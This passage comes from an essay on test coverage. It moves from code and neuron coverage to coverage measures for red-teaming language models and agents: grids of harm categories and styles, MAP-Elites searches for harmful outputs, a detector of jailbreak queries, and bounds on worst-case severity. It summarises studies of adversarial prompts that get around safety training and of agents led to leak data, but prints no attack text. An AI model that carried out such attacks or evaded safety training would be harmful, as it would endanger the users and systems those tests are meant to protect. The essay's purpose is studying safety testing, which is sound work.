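Across suites of all sizes, τ ranged from 0.79 to 0.95. But a larger suite covers more code and kills more mutants, so size alone could produce this correlation. The correlation was always lower among suites of equal size. For Apache POI, a library for Microsoft documents, it dropped from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85, depending on suite size. For Joda Time, a date library, it dropped from at least 0.80 to practically zero. In a second measure, Inozemtseva and Holmes counted only the mutants in code that a suite had executed, to see how thoroughly the suite checked that code. On that measure, correlations at equal size were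 generally low. Stricter kinds of coverage correlated no more strongly than statement coverage did.

Even the moderate correlations may overstate how well coverage predicts whether a test suite will find real faults. A suite can kill a mutant only in code it executes, and mutation tools spread mutants evenly through a program. Groce and colleagues point out that real faults need not be spread that way.

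Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size*, object to holding size fixed at all. Developers write tests to exercise some behaviour, not to reach a set number, and the suite grows as a result. If coverage works by prompting people to write the tests that are missing, a comparison at equal size removes much of its effect and leaves mostly chance differences between suites.

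Groce and colleagues had found the same problem with 192 test suites for a JavaScript engine. Half came from a random test generator and half from an improved version of it. The correlation τ between branch coverage and the number of faults found was 0.23 over all the suites, but 0.07 or less within each half. Coverage helped to identify the better generator, but it could not identify which suites from the same generator found more faults.

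Chen and colleagues also object on statistical grounds. If the outcome is whether a suite finds one particular fault, its correlation with a continuous measure such as coverage can't reach 1. If coverage is normally distributed, the maximum is about 0.8 when half the suites find the fault and 0.58 when nine in ten do. In one of their examples, 23 of 6,068 tests reveal the fault, so a random tenth of the tests includes at least one of the 23 about 91% of the time, and even a perfect relationship would look mediocre. This is a serious problem for studies of single faults. It doesn't explain the drop that Inozemtseva and Holmes found, because they measured the share of thousands of mutants that each suite detected, but the objection about how suites grow does apply to that study.

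Chen and colleagues then compared methods of choosing tests for 231 real faults in Java programs. One method went through the developers' tests in random order and kept each test that added coverage. On average, the resulting suites were more likely to find the fault than random selections of the same size, so coverage does carry information beyond suite size. But when the researchers took suites that found a fault and removed tests without reducing coverage, many no longer found it. When they removed tests while still killing the same mutants, the suites mostly still found the fault.

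Only the practical advice of the 2014 study still holds. That advice is to use coverage to find under-tested code and not as a target for quality.

### What a tester can use coverage for

Testers use coverage to find untested parts, to guide a search, and to certify that a test suite is adequate. Much of the disagreement comes from treating these uses as one.

Finding untested parts requires only that a test can't reveal a fault in an item without exercising that item. This is true of lines of code almost by definition.

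To guide a search, new coverage has to lead to new failures more often than chance would, but not necessarily every time. EvoSuite's archive relies on this tendency, and the selection experiment by Chen and colleagues supports it.

Certifying adequacy is far more demanding, because a few tests of an item must then represent every other input that exercises it. The courier's function fails this requirement because every weight up to 20 kg takes the same branch, but the fee is wrong for only one of them.

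Premise 3 is about finding untested parts, so it could hold for language models even if no coverage score could ever justify a release. It still requires a list whose unexercised items the tester can interpret.

### Counting neurons

Code coverage can't provide that list for a neural network, since a typical network runs the same code for every input and only the numbers it computes change. A network consists of many small units called neurons, and each one computes a number, its activation, from the numbers it receives.

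Neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose activation exceeds a threshold t for at least one test:

NC = |{n : out(n, x) > t for some test x}| / |N|

Here N is the set of neurons, and out(n, x) is the activation of neuron n on input x, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Take a network with four neurons and a suite of two tests:

| Neuron | Test A | Test B | Active at t = 0.5? | Fifths touched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
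| 1 | 0.90 | 0.85 | Yes | 1 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.30 | No | 2 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.10 | Yes | 2 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.70 | Yes | 2 |

Coverage is 3/4 with a threshold of 0.5. For the same network and tests, it drops to 1/4 with a threshold of 0.75 and rises to 4/4 with a threshold of 0.2.

The k-multisection variant divides the range of values that each neuron had during training into k equal sections and counts how many the tests touch. If every neuron ranged from 0 to 1 and k is 5, the two tests touch 1 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 7 of the 20 sections, so coverage is 35%. Neuron 1 counts as covered under the simple definition, but the tests miss four of its five sections.

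*DeepXplore* (2017) introduced neuron coverage. It altered images to make similar networks disagree while activating new neurons. It argued that neuron coverage leaves room for improvement where code coverage doesn't. On three networks that read handwritten digits, the standard test set of 10,000 images activated only 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons. *DeepGauge* (2018) added the k-multisection variant and other criteria. It found that coverage tended to rise when adversarial examples (inputs with small changes that make a network err) were added to a test suite.

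That result shows that adding failures tends to raise coverage, but a tester needs to know whether raising coverage tends to reveal failures. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argued that the failures credited to high coverage more likely came from the accompanying search for adversarial inputs. It also found adversarial examples throughout the many small sections into which such criteria divide the space, so an untested section doesn't particularly indicate where failures lie.

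Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) ran the most thorough test of neuron coverage in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* They added a term to two standard methods for making adversarial images. The term rewarded more even activation across each layer, which raised neuron coverage. By varying its strength and other settings, they generated 2,095 test suites with over 200,000 images in total for eight networks that read digits, classified photographs or steered cars.

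Neuron coverage had a strong positive correlation with the share of images that fooled the network in only 2 of 64 results, and a negative correlation in 33. Higher coverage also tended to make the images less natural, with a negative correlation between coverage and naturalness in 44 of 64 results, and it often biased the networks' answers towards certain categories.

The added term competes with the original aim of fooling the network, so some loss was to be expected. The study is therefore strong evidence against maximising neuron coverage in a search, but weaker evidence on whether inactive neurons indicate gaps in an existing test suite. Harel-Canada and colleagues warn against making neuron coverage the objective, but they don't call the measure useless.

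*Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes an earlier experiment in which researchers retrained networks on tests from a coverage-driven generator. Coverage rose, but the networks' quality did not improve.

More elaborate measures can lose the properties that make coverage useful. Neural Coverage (NLC), from 2023, replaces thresholds with the variances and covariances of activations. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) shows that this measure can fall when a tester adds tests. If two tests give a neuron the activations 10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two tests with activations 5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5, even though the suite still contains the first two. NLC's inventors suggested ignoring any test that lowers the score, but then the score depends on the order of the tests.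 In experiments, order alone reduced the score by up to 10.42%. NLC also has no maximum, so a tester can't tell what share of the testing is done.

### Activation patterns in language models

Size is the immediate obstacle to measuring neuron coverage in language models. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models*, ruled out k-multisection coverage because it requires the range of each neuron's activations over all the training data. Storing the activations for 8,000 queries took 5.2 terabytes. They tried simpler criteria on four open models with 125 million to 27 billion parameters.

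One study measured how much neuron coverage rose when 500 queries were added to 1,500 ordinary ones. In the models' attention layers, which combine information from different parts of the text, adding 500 paraphrases of existing queries raised coverage by 3.16% on average. Adding 500 adversarial queries, written to get around safety training, raised it by 15.23%. Adversarial queries evidently activate neurons that ordinary queries leave inactive.

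Zhou and colleagues used this difference to build a detector. For each query, a small classifier receives the number of active neurons in each block of the model and labels the query as ordinary or adversarial. After training on 2,500 examples of each, it averaged 93.61% accuracy over three models. It also detected types of attack that were missing from its training data, though less reliably in some cases, with accuracy on one type ranging from 77% to 88.5%.

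The detector's accuracy doesn't show that neuron coverage can reveal gaps in a test suite. The detector classifies one query at a time, whereas coverage is a property of a whole suite. The detector also can't identify untested neurons, because its input is only the number of active neurons in a block. And it could flag all 500 queries in a suite built from a single adversarial template, even though the suite tries no other method of attack.

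A detector learns to tell two kinds of input apart from examples of each, but a claim of completeness is about kinds of input for which nobody has examples. If a model gives a harmful answer to an ordinary-looking question about medicine doses, a detector of adversarial prompts will probably label the question as ordinary, and no list will show that the failure is missing.

The detector also seems to recognise how attacks are written rather than whether they succeed. Two of its three models had no safety training, so the attacks had no learned refusals to overcome, yet it still reached 95.23% and 91.69% on those models. Zhou and colleagues say the unusual templates and instructions in such queries may cause the high coverage.

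A small pilot in the same study tested whether coverage could guide a search. GPT-4 repeatedly rewrote adversarial queries for Llama 2, and the researchers chose which rewrites to build on either by coverage gain or at random. The EvoTox comparison lacked this kind of control. By the fifth round, there were 32 successful queries with coverage guidance and 12 with random selection. But the counts were already 6 and 2 in the first round, before either method had selected a rewrite, so at least some of the gap probably came from chance.

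### Lists built from known harms

Newer criteria replace neurons with features that are supposed to mean something. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RACC*, start from a calibration set of 100 harmful prompts that covers the categories of interest. They record the model's internal activations on these prompts and apply principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the prompts differ most. For a new prompt x, the strength of direction j is

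fⱼ(x) = vⱼ · (h(x) − μ₀)

where h(x) is the vector of activations, μ₀ is its average over the calibration set and vⱼ is the direction. With 64 directions, the simplest of RACC's six criteria is the share of directions on which at least one test exceeds a threshold. Another divides each direction into ten levels of intensity, much like k-multisection coverage. Others count pairs of directions that are active together, or clusters of similar prompts that the suite has reached.

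Wei and colleagues compared these criteria with five neuron-based ones on three open models of about seven billion parameters. They started with a suite of harmful prompts and added equal numbers of different kinds of prompt. The table gives the average rise in coverage on two public collections of harmful prompts.

| Prompts added | RACC, SorryBench | Neurons, SorryBench | RACC, ORBench | Neurons, ORBench |
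|---|---|---|---|---|
| More harmful prompts | 5.8% | 8.8% | 11.0% | 7.9% |
| Paraphrases | 1.7% | 7.8% | 6.7% | 21.7% |
| Harmless prompts | 0.8% | 21.6% | 2.7% | 43.3% |
| Successful attacks | 7.7% | 9.6% | 17.9% | 12.9% |

Harmless prompts raised coverage under the neuron criteria far more than successful attacks did. This makes sense, since a request for a recipe exercises parts of a model that threats and insults don't, but it makes neuron coverage a poor measure of a safety test suite. Harmless prompts hardly raised coverage under RACC.

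RACC also increases with the number of harm categories in a suite. For suites of 100 prompts, going from two categories to ten raised RACC by 52% on average, compared with 1% for the neuron criteria. Because the suites were equal in size, this result avoids the confounding by suite size in the older studies of code coverage.

In another experiment, half of the prompts in the pool were paraphrases or harmless, and the researchers used coverage to decide which half to keep. With RACC, 70% of the selected SorryBench prompts were useful. With neuron coverage, only 25% were, less than the 50% expected from random selection. RACC is therefore a plausible tool for removing redundant tests from a large collection.

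RACC's weakness as a test of completeness is that its score depends on the calibration set. Wei and colleagues built calibration sets from two categories of harm and then measured test suites of equal size. Suites from two other categories scored 25% lower on average than suites from the same two. The researchers count this in RACC's favour because it shows that the score reflects the harms they specified. But a tester looking for unknown failures would want a new kind of harm to raise the score, and here it lowers it. A high score also would not show that the tests omit a category missing from the calibration set.

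Ignoring harmless prompts has a similar drawback. RACC is designed to treat them as invalid tests that should not increase coverage, so a suite it selects would contain few of them, even though a harmful answer in everyday use may well follow an innocent question.

*Less is Enough* (2026) measures coverage with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses a model's activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Coverage is the share of task-relevant features that the data activate. The paper uses this measure to choose varied synthetic data, not to test safety. It proves that the measure is exact, whereas clustering similar activations gives only an approximation. But the exactness follows from the definition, and someone still has to decide which features are relevant. The measure also misses any harm that activates no feature on the list.

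Another approach takes the list from written requirements. In *Prompt Coverage Adequacy* (2026), a requirement Rᵢ counts as covered by a test T if drawing the model's attention to Rᵢ makes the test less surprising:

H(T | … Rᵢ⁺ …) − H(T | R) < τ

H is the model's surprisal, which is higher for less probable text. R is the full set of requirements, and Rᵢ⁺ is the emphasised one. The threshold τ (not Kendall's τ here) is zero or negative. Suppose a test has a surprisal of 50 bits under the full set and 44 bits with a rule about refunds emphasised. The difference is −6, so with a threshold of −2 the test covers that rule, because −6 is below −2.

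This measure depends on how the model interprets the rule, so the wrong test could get credit if the model misreads it. But an uncovered requirement is easier to act on than an inactive neuron, because it describes what the system should do and a tester can write a test for it.

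## Coverage of behaviours and categories

Testers can also define coverage by what prompts ask for and how the model answers, which doesn't require access to the model's internals. The items to cover are then topics, writing styles or languages, and a gap is easy to interpret. If no test covers privacy violations in slang, for example, a tester knows to write one. What a tester learns from a covered item is less clear.

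### A grid of topics and styles

Public collections of test prompts are often unbalanced. In *ASTRAL*, Ugarte, Valle and colleagues (2025) mention a safety dataset with 839 entries about drugs, only one of which refers to fentanyl, the leading cause of drug deaths. Their tool, also called ASTRAL, avoids such imbalances by covering all 420 combinations of 14 categories of harm (such as financial crime), 6 writing styles (such as slang or misspellings) and 5 persuasion techniques (such as citing an expert). A language model writes the same number of prompts for each combination, the system under test answers them, and a judge classifies the answers as safe, unsafe or unknown.

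With three prompts per combination, or 1,260 tests, ASTRAL nearly always found more failures than 1,260 prompts from an existing dataset. On five of the seven models, all now outdated, at least two of ASTRAL's three versions found more than twice as many. These results don't show whether or how much the grid helped, because no version ran without it. The dataset sample was also balanced across the 14 categories, and ASTRAL's generator had other advantages. It could draw on 20 prompts per category that had already made GPT-3.5 fail, and one version could search the news.

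Arrieta, Ugarte and colleagues (2025), in *Early External Safety Testing of OpenAI's o3-mini*, used the same grid on a pre-release model. They ran 10,080 prompts, 24 for each combination, and read the answers the judge had labelled unsafe or unknown. They confirmed 87 failures. Of these, 33 concerned controversial political topics, 14 animal abuse and 13 terrorism or organised crime. None concerned self-harm. The tests covered all 420 combinations, but the failures came from at most 87 of them, or 21%.

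The remaining combinations may still be unsafe. If prompts of a certain kind fail 5% of the time, all 24 tests will pass with a probability of 0.95²⁴, or 29%. A filter in OpenAI's service also rejected nearly 45% of the prompts before they reached the model. Those results apply to the service as a whole and don't show how the model would behave behind a different filter.

Prompts within one combination can also differ in ways that the grid doesn't record. Arrieta and colleagues used the same version of ASTRAL to generate prompts in November 2024 and January 2025. Of the political prompts, 2 of 90 (2%) failed in the first batch and 29 of 450 (6%) in the second. The difference could be chance, but the researchers suspect that current events caused it, since many of the January prompts referred to a pardon by Donald Trump. If they are right, the failures depended on something that was not among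 the grid's features.

### Covering pairs instead of every combination

Each new feature multiplies the size of the grid. Adding ten languages to ASTRAL's grid would produce 4,200 combinations, and also adding four conversation lengths would produce 16,800. With v values each, n features give v^n combinations.

Ugarte and colleagues therefore propose combinatorial testing for larger grids. A tester chooses a number t and makes sure that, for any t features, every combination of their values occurs in at least one test. With t = 2, this is called pairwise testing. Suppose a tester of the railway chatbot varies the topic, language and tone of a question, with two values for each. There are eight combinations, but four tests are enough to cover all the pairs:

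| Test | Topic | Language | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tickets | English | Polite |
| 2 | Tickets | French | Angry |
| 3 | Pets | English | Angry |
| 4 | Pets | French | Polite |

Test 2 reveals a failure that occurs whenever someone is angry in French, but all four tests pass if the chatbot fails only when someone is angry in French about a pet.

The reduction is much larger for bigger grids. *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the example of a smartphone app that has to work under 172,800 combinations of settings. A set of 29 tests covers every pair of values, 137 tests cover every triple, and 625 cover every combination of four. For n features with v values each, the number of tests needed to cover every combination of t values grows roughly as v^t log n, so adding a feature requires few extra tests but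 raising t requires many. For ASTRAL's three features, 84 prompts would cover all pairs, which is the minimum because each of the 14 categories has to occur with each of the 6 styles. Covering all triples would take all 420 prompts.

Combinatorial testing relies on what NIST calls the interaction rule: most failures depend on one or two factors, and progressively fewer depend on three or more. In a NASA database application, 67% of the failures involved only one input value, 93% involved at most two, and 98% at most three. No failure in any of the systems studied involved more than six. Even so, NIST warns that pairwise testing may miss 10% to 40% or more of bugs.

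These figures come from conventional software, where a failure often depends on a few conditions in the code. A language model's answer can depend on the whole wording of a prompt, so its failures may involve more factors, including some that nobody has listed. In a conventional program, a faulty pair of values typically causes a failure in every test that contains it, so one test per pair is enough. Because a language model's output can vary randomly, a pair may only make a failure more likely. If angry French questions cause failures 2% of the time, a tester needs 149 of them for a 95% chance of seeing a failure.

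"Pairwise coverage" can also mean different things. In *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement Concepts and Applications*, Kuhn, Dominguez Mendoza and colleagues consider four yes-or-no features and the tests 0000, 0110, 1001 and 0111. The features form six pairs, each with four possible combinations of values. The tests include 19 of these 24 combinations, so coverage is 79%. A stricter definition counts only the pairs for which all four combinations are tested. Two of the six pairs meet it, so coverage is 33%.

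Such measures are also useful for existing tests. Kuhn and colleagues applied them to a suite of more than 7,000 tests for spacecraft software. Its developers had not aimed for combinatorial coverage, but the suite contained every combination of values for 82% of the pairs of features. A developer could do the same with a large collection of safety prompts by labelling each prompt's topic, style and language, then write new prompts only for the missing pairs of labels.

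### MAP-Elites on a small grid

ASTRAL gives every combination the same number of tests, regardless of earlier results. Quality-diversity search also uses a grid, but it improves the prompts in each cell as it runs. The standard algorithm is MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune introduced in 2015. It keeps an archive of the best-scoring input found in each cell, called the cell's elite. At each step, the algorithm picks an occupied cell at random, varies its elite, scores the new input and finds its cell. The new input enters the archive if that cell is empty or the input scores higher than the current elite.

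Suppose a tester wants to find rude answers from the railway chatbot. The grid has three topics and three tones, and a judge scores rudeness from 0 to 1. The archive starts with a polite question about tickets (0.1) and a neutral question about delays (0.2). Five steps might go as follows:

1. The algorithm picks the neutral question about delays and has it rewritten in an angry tone. The answer scores 0.5. The cell for angry questions about delays is empty, so the algorithm stores the prompt there.
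2. It picks this new prompt and changes the topic to pets. The answer scores only 0.4, but the cell is empty, so the prompt stays.
3. It picks the polite question about tickets and makes it angry. The answer scores 0.6, and the prompt fills another empty cell.
4. It picks the angry question about pets and changes the topic to delays. The answer scores 0.3. The elite in that cell has 0.5, so the algorithm discards the new prompt.
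5. It picks the angry question about tickets and changes the topic to delays. The answer scores 0.7, and the prompt replaces the elite that had 0.5.

The archive now looks like this:

| | Polite | Neutral | Angry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tickets | 0.1 | – | 0.6 |
| Delays | – | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Pets | – | – | 0.4 |

The best prompt descends from the one that scored 0.1. A search that kept only its best prompt, as EvoTox does, would have discarded the 0.1 prompt at the start. MAP-Elites keeps it because no other prompt falls in its cell.

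According to Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, it was Rainbow Teaming, a method that Samvelyan and colleagues published in 2024, that introduced this kind of evolution to the search for harmful outputs. Wang and colleagues use a similar grid of 14 categories of risk and 11 styles of attack, or 154 cells, and measure an archive in two ways:

coverage = filled cells / all cells

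QD-score = sum of the scores of all elites

In the chatbot example, coverage is 5/9, or 56%, and the QD-score is 0.1 + 0.6 + 0.2 + 0.7 + 0.4 = 2.0. Coverage counts a cell as filled whatever its score, so the polite question about tickets counts as much as the angry question about delays. The QD-score adds up the scores, so it can't distinguish a few serious failures from many mild ones. Two cells scoring 1 each give a QD-score of 2.0, as do nine cells scoring about 0.22 each.

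Both measures also depend on how inputs are labelled. ASTRAL, for example, instructs its generator to write in slang and then counts the prompt as slang, so its coverage is complete by design. Wang and colleagues use one model to classify the style of each prompt and another, Llama Guard 3, to classify the type of harm. This can detect when a generator ignores its instructions, but any classifier error puts a prompt in the wrong cell.

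Wang and colleagues trained several small models to write prompts, each responsible for some of the styles, instead of searching for individual prompts. They report about 28% better coverage and a 26% better QD-score than earlier methods of training such models. However, the new method rewarded a model for hitting a requested cell, while the earlier methods did not aim to fill this grid. Llama Guard 3 also supplied both the training reward and the scores afterwards. The improvement therefore shows that a model can learn to fill a given grid, but it is weaker evidence that the additional prompts expose different weaknesses.

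### Different cells, similar prompts

A full archive can still contain mostly the same failure. *T-MAP* (2026) raises this problem for agents, which are language models that can use tools such as email. Its archive has 64 cells, one for each combination of 8 risk categories and 8 attack styles. A search could fill most of them by putting one request in different styles, even if the agent took the same actions each time. The paper therefore also counts the distinct sequences of tool use that achieved a harmful goal, and measures how similar the prompts are in wording and meaning.

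With the paper's own method, the prompts in about 37 cells (57.8%) fully achieved their goal. But across all the prompts it tried, the method found only about 22 distinct successful sequences on average, so at least 15 of the successful cells must have repeated a sequence from another cell. Some of these repeats may still be different failures, since an agent can use the same email tool to send a threat and to leak a password, but it would be a mistake to count the 37 cells as 37 separate weaknesses.

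The grid may be part of the problem, since its designer chooses the categories in advance. Shelar and Desell let the groups form during the search instead. Their program sorts prompts into "species" of similar prompts and mostly chooses parents from within these species. They compared two measures of similarity, the distance between embeddings and a model's estimate of whether two prompts imply each other. They also compared two grouping rules. One gives each species a leader, and prompts join if they are close enough to it. The other links neighbouring prompts into chains, so two dissimilar prompts can end up in the same species if a series of intermediate prompts connects them.

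The species depended heavily on the choice of measure and rule. Shelar and Desell first grouped 3,139 prompts from earlier runs. With embeddings, the chain rule produced 167 species, and 1.7% of their members were off-topic. With the implication measure, the same rule sorted the same prompts into 10 species, and 80.6% of their members were off-topic. One of these species contained 96% of all grouped prompts. The number of species therefore reflects the grouping method as much as the variety of the prompts.

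They then ran each configuration ten times, with 2,000 evaluations per run. The table shows the median number of species and the median score of the 50 best prompts in each run.

| Similarity | Grouping | Species | Score of best 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | Leaders | 89 | 0.69 |
| Embeddings | Chains | 55 | 0.80 |
| Implication | Leaders | 60.5 | 0.63 |
| Implication | Chains | 2 | 0.80 |
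| None | None | – | 0.60 |

The chain rule had higher medians, but ten runs were too few to show that it was better. The 95% intervals for its advantage ran from −0.11 to 0.22 with embeddings and from −0.004 to 0.32 with the implication measure. The two rules also differed in which prompts they kept as possible parents, so even a clear difference would not have shown the effect of grouping alone.

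More species did not lead to more varied results. The best prompts became more alike during the search in every configuration, and neither grouping rule consistently slowed this. The configuration with two species tied for the highest score, but many of its best prompts were variants of a few starting prompts. One starting prompt accounted for 34 of the 70 ungrouped prompts that scored above 0.9. With embeddings and chains, by contrast, 21 species reached that level and covered 20 different topics. Counting the topics among the successful prompts reveals whether the extra species contained anything new, which a count of species would not show.

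### Visited, exploited and repaired cells

A filled cell may contain a refusal or a serious failure, which a developer may since have fixed. *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (Shihab and Afrin, 2026) distinguishes these cases. It tests process reward models, which score each step of a written solution, usually to a maths problem. Developers use the scores to select good solutions or to train other models. A failure here is an edit that makes a correct solution wrong but raises its score. The failure's severity is the size of that rise, and a cell's severity is the largest rise that any edit in the cell can cause.

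They distinguish three kinds of cell:

- A visited cell is one in which the search has scored at least one candidate.
- An exploited cell is one in which it has found a failure.
- A repaired cell is one for which, after a fix, there is a valid upper limit on the severity of every possible failure in it.

Wang and colleagues measure coverage by counting visited cells. The ASTRAL tests of o3-mini visited every cell and exploited at most 21% of them. If a search visits a cell without exploiting it, either the system is safe there or the search was too weak, and the archive alone can't show which. A high share of exploited cells means that the search was effective and the system has widespread problems. Only the share of repaired cells measures safety. It is the hardest share to establish because a limit has to hold for inputs that nobody has tried.

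Shihab and Afrin's experiment on a reward model from the Qwen family shows how far practice is from that standard. Their grid combined five kinds of edit with five sizes, giving 25 cells. MAP-Elites tried 45 edits on each of 107 problems and exploited 10 cells, raising the score by at most 0.294 on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding plausible checking steps after a wrong answer was most effective, because each added step scored well and raised the average. Random edits and a systematic pass through the grid each exploited 12 cells, so MAP-Elites had no advantage. This is not surprising, since the 45 edits allowed per problem outnumbered the 25 cells.

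The researchers then retrained the reward model on some of the failures and searched again on other problems. The number of problems with a failure dropped from 8 out of 54 to between 2 and 4, depending on the run. The largest rise shrank proportionally less, from 0.333 to between 0.177 and 0.212. Retraining on failures from random search worked at least as well, so the variety in the archive did not improve the repair. The second search could also have missed failures, so a cell in which it found none would still not count as repaired under the strict definition.

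### Why coverage can't bound the worst case

Shihab and Afrin prove that the share of cells a developer has repaired cannot, by itself, guarantee that the worst remaining failure is less severe than before. Suppose every cell in a grid has the same severity, and the developer repairs some of them perfectly, so that their severity drops to zero. Any cell left unrepaired keeps its original severity, so the worst case is the same whether the developer has repaired 10% of the cells or 99%.

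The repaired share does limit the average. Let ρ be the share of repaired cells, ε the highest severity left in any of them, and U the highest severity in the others. If the repair makes no other cell worse, then

average severity ≤ ρε + (1 − ρ)U

With ρ = 0.9, ε = 0.02 and U = 0.8, the average severity is at most 0.018 + 0.08 = 0.098, while the worst cell can still have a severity of 0.8. Repairs can also increase severity in unrepaired cells, so the full theorem adds a term for the largest such increase. The average weights all cells equally, so if most users' messages fall into the unrepaired tenth, the average severity that users encounter could be close to 0.8.

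The grid in the proof is artificial, but a simulation by Shihab and Afrin gives a similar result on a more natural one. Their grid has 24 × 24 = 576 cells, and severity varies smoothly across it, with a few high peaks and a maximum of 1. MAP-Elites explored the grid one neighbouring cell at a time, and an idealised repair reduced the severity of every visited cell to 0.017.

| Evaluations | Cells repaired | Worst severity left |
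|---|---|---|
| 200 | 29% | 1.000 |
| 500 | 55% | 0.954 |
| 1,000 | 82% | 0.954 |
| 2,000 | 96% | 0.616 |
| 4,000 | 99.8% | 0.149 |
| 8,000 | 100% | 0.017 |

Between 500 and 1,000 evaluations, the search reached about 150 more cells without lowering the worst severity. At 96% coverage, the worst severity was still 0.616, about 15 times the 0.04 that the tempting rule would predict. MAP-Elites chooses its starting cells at random rather than by severity, so it can easily reach a dangerous region late. The exact numbers depend on this particular grid, and the repair was unrealistically good because a single visit fixed a cell.

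This is consistent with Premise 3, which is only about finding what remains untested. A list of topics and styles works well for that within its own categories. But it can't establish that the cells already tested are free of failures, so a developer who reports 96% coverage has shown where testing took place without showing how bad the remaining failures could be.

### What a worst-case guarantee would require

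A limit on the worst case is possible if distances replace cells. Suppose a developer has checked a finite set of attacks after a repair, and each has a severity of at most ε. Let r be the covering radius, the greatest distance from any possible attack to the nearest one in the checked set. Finally, suppose that the severities of two attacks never differ by more than L times the distance between them. Shihab and Afrin show that

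worst severity ≤ ε + L·r

Every attack is within distance r of a checked attack, whose severity is at most ε. Moving from the checked attack to the other can increase severity by at most L·r, so no attack can have severity above ε + L·r. With ε = 0.02, L = 0.5 and r = 0.1, this limit is 0.07.

Shihab and Afrin put figures from the Qwen model into this formula, using a simple distance between cells. The result was 0.48 whether they counted the top 5, 10, 15 or 20 cells as checked, because each set lacked at least one kind of edit, so r stayed at 1. It dropped to 0.02 only when they counted all 25. They present this as an illustration, not a guarantee. Their distance treats all edits in the same cell as identical, and their L of 0.46 is the largest value they observed, so the true value may be higher.

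For prompts, the distance would have to reflect everything that affects the severity of the answer. Topic and style are not enough, since two prompts with the same topic and style can get very different answers. Embedding distance captures more of the prompt, but L still has to hold for every pair of prompts. This is much stricter than Premise 2, under which small changes usually, but not always, have small effects. If one prompt gets a harmless answer (0) and another at a distance of 0.05 gets a fully harmful one (1), L is at least 20. The formula then gives a limit below 1, the highest possible severity, only if r is less than 0.05.

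Such a small r would require an enormous number of tests. The checked prompts would have to lie close to every prompt anyone could write, including kinds that the tester's generator never produces. The number needed grows roughly as (1/r)^k, where k is the number of independent ways prompts can vary. If k were only 10, halving r would require about 1,000 times as many prompts. The embeddings Shelar and Desell used have 384 dimensions.

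## Overfitted tests

Premise 4 is that the failures a search finds are real and general. The search itself gives some reason to doubt this, because it tries thousands of inputs and reports only the few that scored best. Some of those inputs expose a fault every time. Others scored well through an accident, as a student may pass an exam by having memorised last year's answers. Statisticians call this overfitting, and a generated test can overfit to four things:

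- the current program's behaviour, if the test treats whatever the program does now as correct
- the score, if the input exploits an error in the fitness function or the judge
- sampling noise, if the input happened to get one unusual answer
- one version of the system, if the failure is real but doesn't occur in the next version or in similar systems.

Tests that are fitted to the current behaviour hide real failures. False failures appear when tests are fitted to the score. Noise makes a failure look more frequent or more severe than it is. A failure specific to one version is real, but it is poor evidence about other versions.

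### Tests that record the fault

EvoSuite and similar tools run a program and write down its output as the expected result. The courier's function described earlier wrongly charges €5 for a parcel of exactly 20 kg. A tool that examined it might generate this test:

```
assert fee(20) == 5
```

The search has found the only weight that exposes the fault, but the assertion (the statement of what the output should be) records the wrong price as correct. The test therefore passes on the faulty program and fails when the programmer corrects the condition, which makes the correction look like a new fault.

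Such tests are meant instead to detect when a later change breaks something that used to work. In *Do Automatically Generated Unit Tests Find Real Faults?*, Shamshiri, Just and colleagues (2015) measured how well such tests do this, using 357 real faults from five Java projects, each with a faulty and a corrected version of the code. The researchers generated tests from the corrected version with EvoSuite, Randoop and the commercial tool AgitarOne, then ran them on the faulty version. Every assertion therefore recorded the corrected behaviour, which is the best case for the tools.

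Together, the tools found 199 of the 357 faults (55.7%), but only 19.9% of the individual test suites found the fault they were run against. In ten attempts at each fault, EvoSuite found 145 faults at least once, 83 in more than half of the attempts and 38 in all ten. A developer who ran it once would therefore have missed many of the faults it could find.

Assertions exposed 146 of the 199 detected faults, and 109 faults caused an unexpected exception or a timeout. Since 56 faults were in both groups, only assertions revealed the remaining 90. If the tools had generated tests from the faulty version, the assertions would have recorded the faulty behaviour as expected, and those 90 faults would have gone unnoticed unless a developer read the tests and spotted the wrong value. At most 109 faults, or 31% of all those studied, would have remained detectable.

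Many tests also failed for reasons unrelated to the fault. On average, 21% of Randoop's tests were flaky, meaning they could fail even on the correct program, for instance because they depended on the system clock. Of AgitarOne's failing tests, 46% failed for unrelated reasons, such as relying on simulated components that no longer matched the code. Shamshiri and colleagues removed both kinds before counting.

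Crashes can be false alarms too, even though a test can detect one without a recorded output. *1600 Faults in 100 Projects*, by Fraser and Arcuri, used undeclared exceptions as the oracle, and only two in five of the classes that threw one contained a real fault. Many of the other exceptions arose because the test had called the code in a way its programmer never intended.

Searches for harmful text are less prone to this kind of overfitting, because a judge decides whether the text is harmful, without relying on the model's past behaviour. The problem returns when testers treat an earlier version's answers as correct. Suppose the railway chatbot has always told passengers, wrongly, that an expired ticket is valid for another day. A test that stores this answer as correct will pass until the chatbot's mistake is fixed, and then it will fail.

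### Repairs that pass the tests that guided them

Automated program repair reverses the search by holding the tests fixed and looking for a change to the code, called a patch, that makes the program pass them. A patch's fitness is the number of tests the program passes with it.

Suppose the courier's programmer supplies three tests: a 10 kg parcel costs €5, a 20 kg parcel costs €15 and a 30 kg parcel costs €15. A program with the condition changed to `weight > 10` passes all three, but it charges €15 for a 12 kg parcel, which the original program priced correctly.

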